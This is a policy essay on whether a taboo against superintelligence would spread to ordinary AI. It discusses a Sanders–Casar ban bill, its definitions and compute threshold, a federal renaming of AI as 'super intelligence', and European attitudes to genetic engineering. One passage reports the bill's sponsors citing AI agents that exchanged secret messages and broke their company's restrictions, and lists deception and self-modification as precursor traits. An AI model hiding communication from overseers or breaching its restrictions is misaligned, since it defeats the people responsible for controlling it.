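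A taboo on superintelligence could spread to other AI in any of several ways. One possibility, which surveys can test, is that people put all AI in one category and so extend their condemnation of superintelligence to the rest. Distrust spread similarly from one benefits algorithm to another in Longoni and colleagues' experiments.

The taboo could also spread because its boundary is vague and cautious people keep well away from it. A university might refuse to host harmless research on software that improves its own code because it sounds like a step towards superintelligence. Polls of the public would not detect this, because it could happen even if most people had no objection to the research.

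Finally, politicians could use the case against superintelligence to justify broader restrictions. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). The halt would also limit the computing power available for ordinary AI. A draft from his office quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in support, although the Statement is a call to ban superintelligence and doesn't include a halt to data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The draft also quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training powerful models, so the Statement wasn't its only justification.

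### What the Statement and the Sanders bill would ban

The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The proposed ban is therefore less absolute than the nuclear taboo, which has no agreed procedure for lifting it. The Statement's short introduction describes superintelligence and contrasts it with "innovative AI tools", which it says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

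Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and changed the definition before introducing it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the earlier wording, and Common Dreams quotes the later one.

| Text | How capable the system is | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
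| Bill summary, 3 September 2026 | As good as humans or better, or easy to modify until it is | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Bill, 23 September 2026 | Better than humans | Most domains |

Both versions of the bill would also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow its other abilities. A system needs to meet only one of the two tests. (The poll that found 68% support for the bill described a narrower target, so it may overstate support for the bill itself.)

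The 3 September definition could plausibly cover a good chatbot. It doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or the best specialist, and a chatbot that matches an average person at law, medicine, translation and programming already covers a broad range of fields. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. The later definition is stricter, but it also doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat.

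The Statement's definition is much harder to meet, though an ordinary person still couldn't apply it reliably. A user who sees a chatbot fail at something easy has some evidence that it isn't superintelligent. But if it gives better answers than the user to every question the user can check, the user can't tell from the conversation whether it is better than everyone alive or only better than that user. Finding out would require testing it against the best specialists in many fields. Gizmodo calls superintelligence a "nebulous term" with no clear-cut definition.

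Regulators can use a measure that the public never sees. The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. If an AI chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips would reach that total in:

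10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An inspector can check how many chips a company ran and for how long. But the threshold is low for a bill about superintelligence. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about twice that many operations. The pause would therefore stop work on the successors to today's chatbots, but most programs that read medical scans need far less computing and would fall below the threshold. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

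Roll Call also reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has some merit, since Sanders and Casar's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cited AI agents at OpenAI that had exchanged secret messages and broken the company's restrictions. But under their plan, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to fix its chatbot instead of withdrawing it.

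A law can use a technical boundary like this because inspectors enforce it, but a taboo needs a boundary that ordinary people recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" is an easier limit to keep than "only small ones", because everyone can see when somebody has crossed it. AI improves in steps, and no single step obviously produces superintelligence. To be safe, people might therefore condemn all large new models, which anyone can recognise from a company's announcement. Or nobody might ever object, because each new model seems only slightly better than the last.

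### When the government calls all AI "super intelligence"

The boundary between superintelligence and other AI became harder to explain in September 2026, when Trump announced at the United Nations that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Axios). His reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order to make the change (White House 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that, under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term where the new one applies.

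The order doesn't change the wording of laws. It tells the president's science adviser to write a federal definition that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. If that means whatever the best current systems can do, the definition would change each time a company released a better model, so it would be useless as a limit on what companies may build.

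Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence". Readers couldn't tell from the name whether the report was about ChatGPT, more independent AI agents or a hypothetical machine cleverer than any human. A taboo could spread through the same confusion. Someone who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone might object when the local hospital buys a harmless program called "super intelligence".

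The shared name could also prevent a taboo from forming. A person who uses "super intelligence" every day to write emails would find it hard to believe that it threatens humanity, and a ban on it would sound silly to them. This seems more likely among frequent users of AI, who would connect the name with something they find useful. People who know AI mainly from the news would have less experience of their own to set against a warning, so the taboo might spread further among them.

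All this assumes that the name catches on outside government, which it may not. Even limited use will make polls harder to interpret, because some respondents may now think a question about banning superintelligence is about AI in general. A fall in support for a ban after September 2026 could mean that people had become less worried about superintelligence, or that they didn't want to lose their chatbots. Pollsters can avoid this by describing the system without naming it, as long as they use the same description every time.

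### Modified food and gene therapy in Europe

Europeans' views of genetic engineering show that people can reject one use of a technology for years while accepting another. In 1996, the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asked people whether several applications, including modified food and medicines made with engineered bacteria, were useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage them. The social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues found that people would accept some risk if an application seemed useful and raised no moral concern. Moral doubts acted as a veto whatever people thought of the risks and benefits, which is closer to a taboo than ordinary disapproval is.

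In the 2010 Eurobarometer, after more than a decade of campaigns against genetically modified food, opponents of the food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. In the same survey, 64% approved of gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, although many wanted strict laws to govern it. The questions were worded differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The figures don't rule out some spillover, since approval of gene therapy might have been even higher without the campaigns.

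People probably judged gene therapy and genetically modified food separately for several reasons. Gene therapy offered sick people something they badly wanted, while the first modified crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and shoppers could easily buy ordinary food instead. Patients also agree to a treatment, whereas people feared eating modified food without knowing it. Labels and separate regulators made it easy to refuse the food without refusing the medicine.

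These differences all depend on what people use the technology for, but superintelligence is a level of ability. One general-purpose model can help a doctor, write a student's essay and look for ways to break into a computer, and no label separates its medical use from its other uses. A program that only reads scans is more like gene therapy, because patients can see what it is for and a medical regulator can approve it separately.

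Within farming, the restrictions did spread. In 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that crops made with newer gene-editing methods fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms, even though some of the changes could also arise naturally. Five years later, the European Commission proposed loosening those rules. If a taboo on superintelligence spread the same way, people might become suspicious of more capable chatbots as a group, including those far short of superintelligence, but not of specialised medical software.

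Civilian nuclear power was less protected from a spreading taboo than gene therapy, because a reactor accident can harm people who never chose the risk, and a reactor's electricity is the same to customers as any other. Sanders has compared a possible AI catastrophe to the Chernobyl disaster. People had reasons to fear reactors themselves, so opposition to nuclear power is poor evidence that the taboo on nuclear weapons spread to it.

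### What overreach would cost

ITIF, a technology think tank, called the Sanders and Casar plan "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). He described the plan as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence". That is broader than what its sponsors say they want, but close to what critics fear the plan would become.

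Supporters of a ban think the danger justifies some excess. Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wants "a more measured approach".

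Some invented numbers show what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose that a taboo which spreads beyond superintelligence delays useful medical AI by 20 years, and that this AI would have saved a million lives a year. The delay costs 20 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the spread would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least:

20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

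Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not could easily believe that a wider taboo lowers the risk by that much, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could not, because the taboo would have to remove more risk than there is. Counting future generations would make the spread easier to justify, and counting the lives a safe superintelligence might save would make it harder.

The reduction also has to come from the taboo's spread. If a narrow taboo would already stop companies from building superintelligence, condemning medical software makes no one safer, and the 20 million lives are lost for no benefit. A wider taboo is more useful if the boundary is so unclear that companies could cross it by accident, or could keep building larger models while denying that any of them was superintelligent. It would then be sensible to stop well short of the boundary, but this justifies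 restricting the largest general models, not a program that only reads scans.

A wide taboo might also be hard to maintain. Europeans gave up little by refusing genetically modified food, since the shops were full of ordinary food. But half of Americans already use AI to research topics, and a wide taboo would require many of them to give up something they find useful. If they ignored the taboo when using a chatbot, they might take it less seriously when a company proposed to build a superintelligence.
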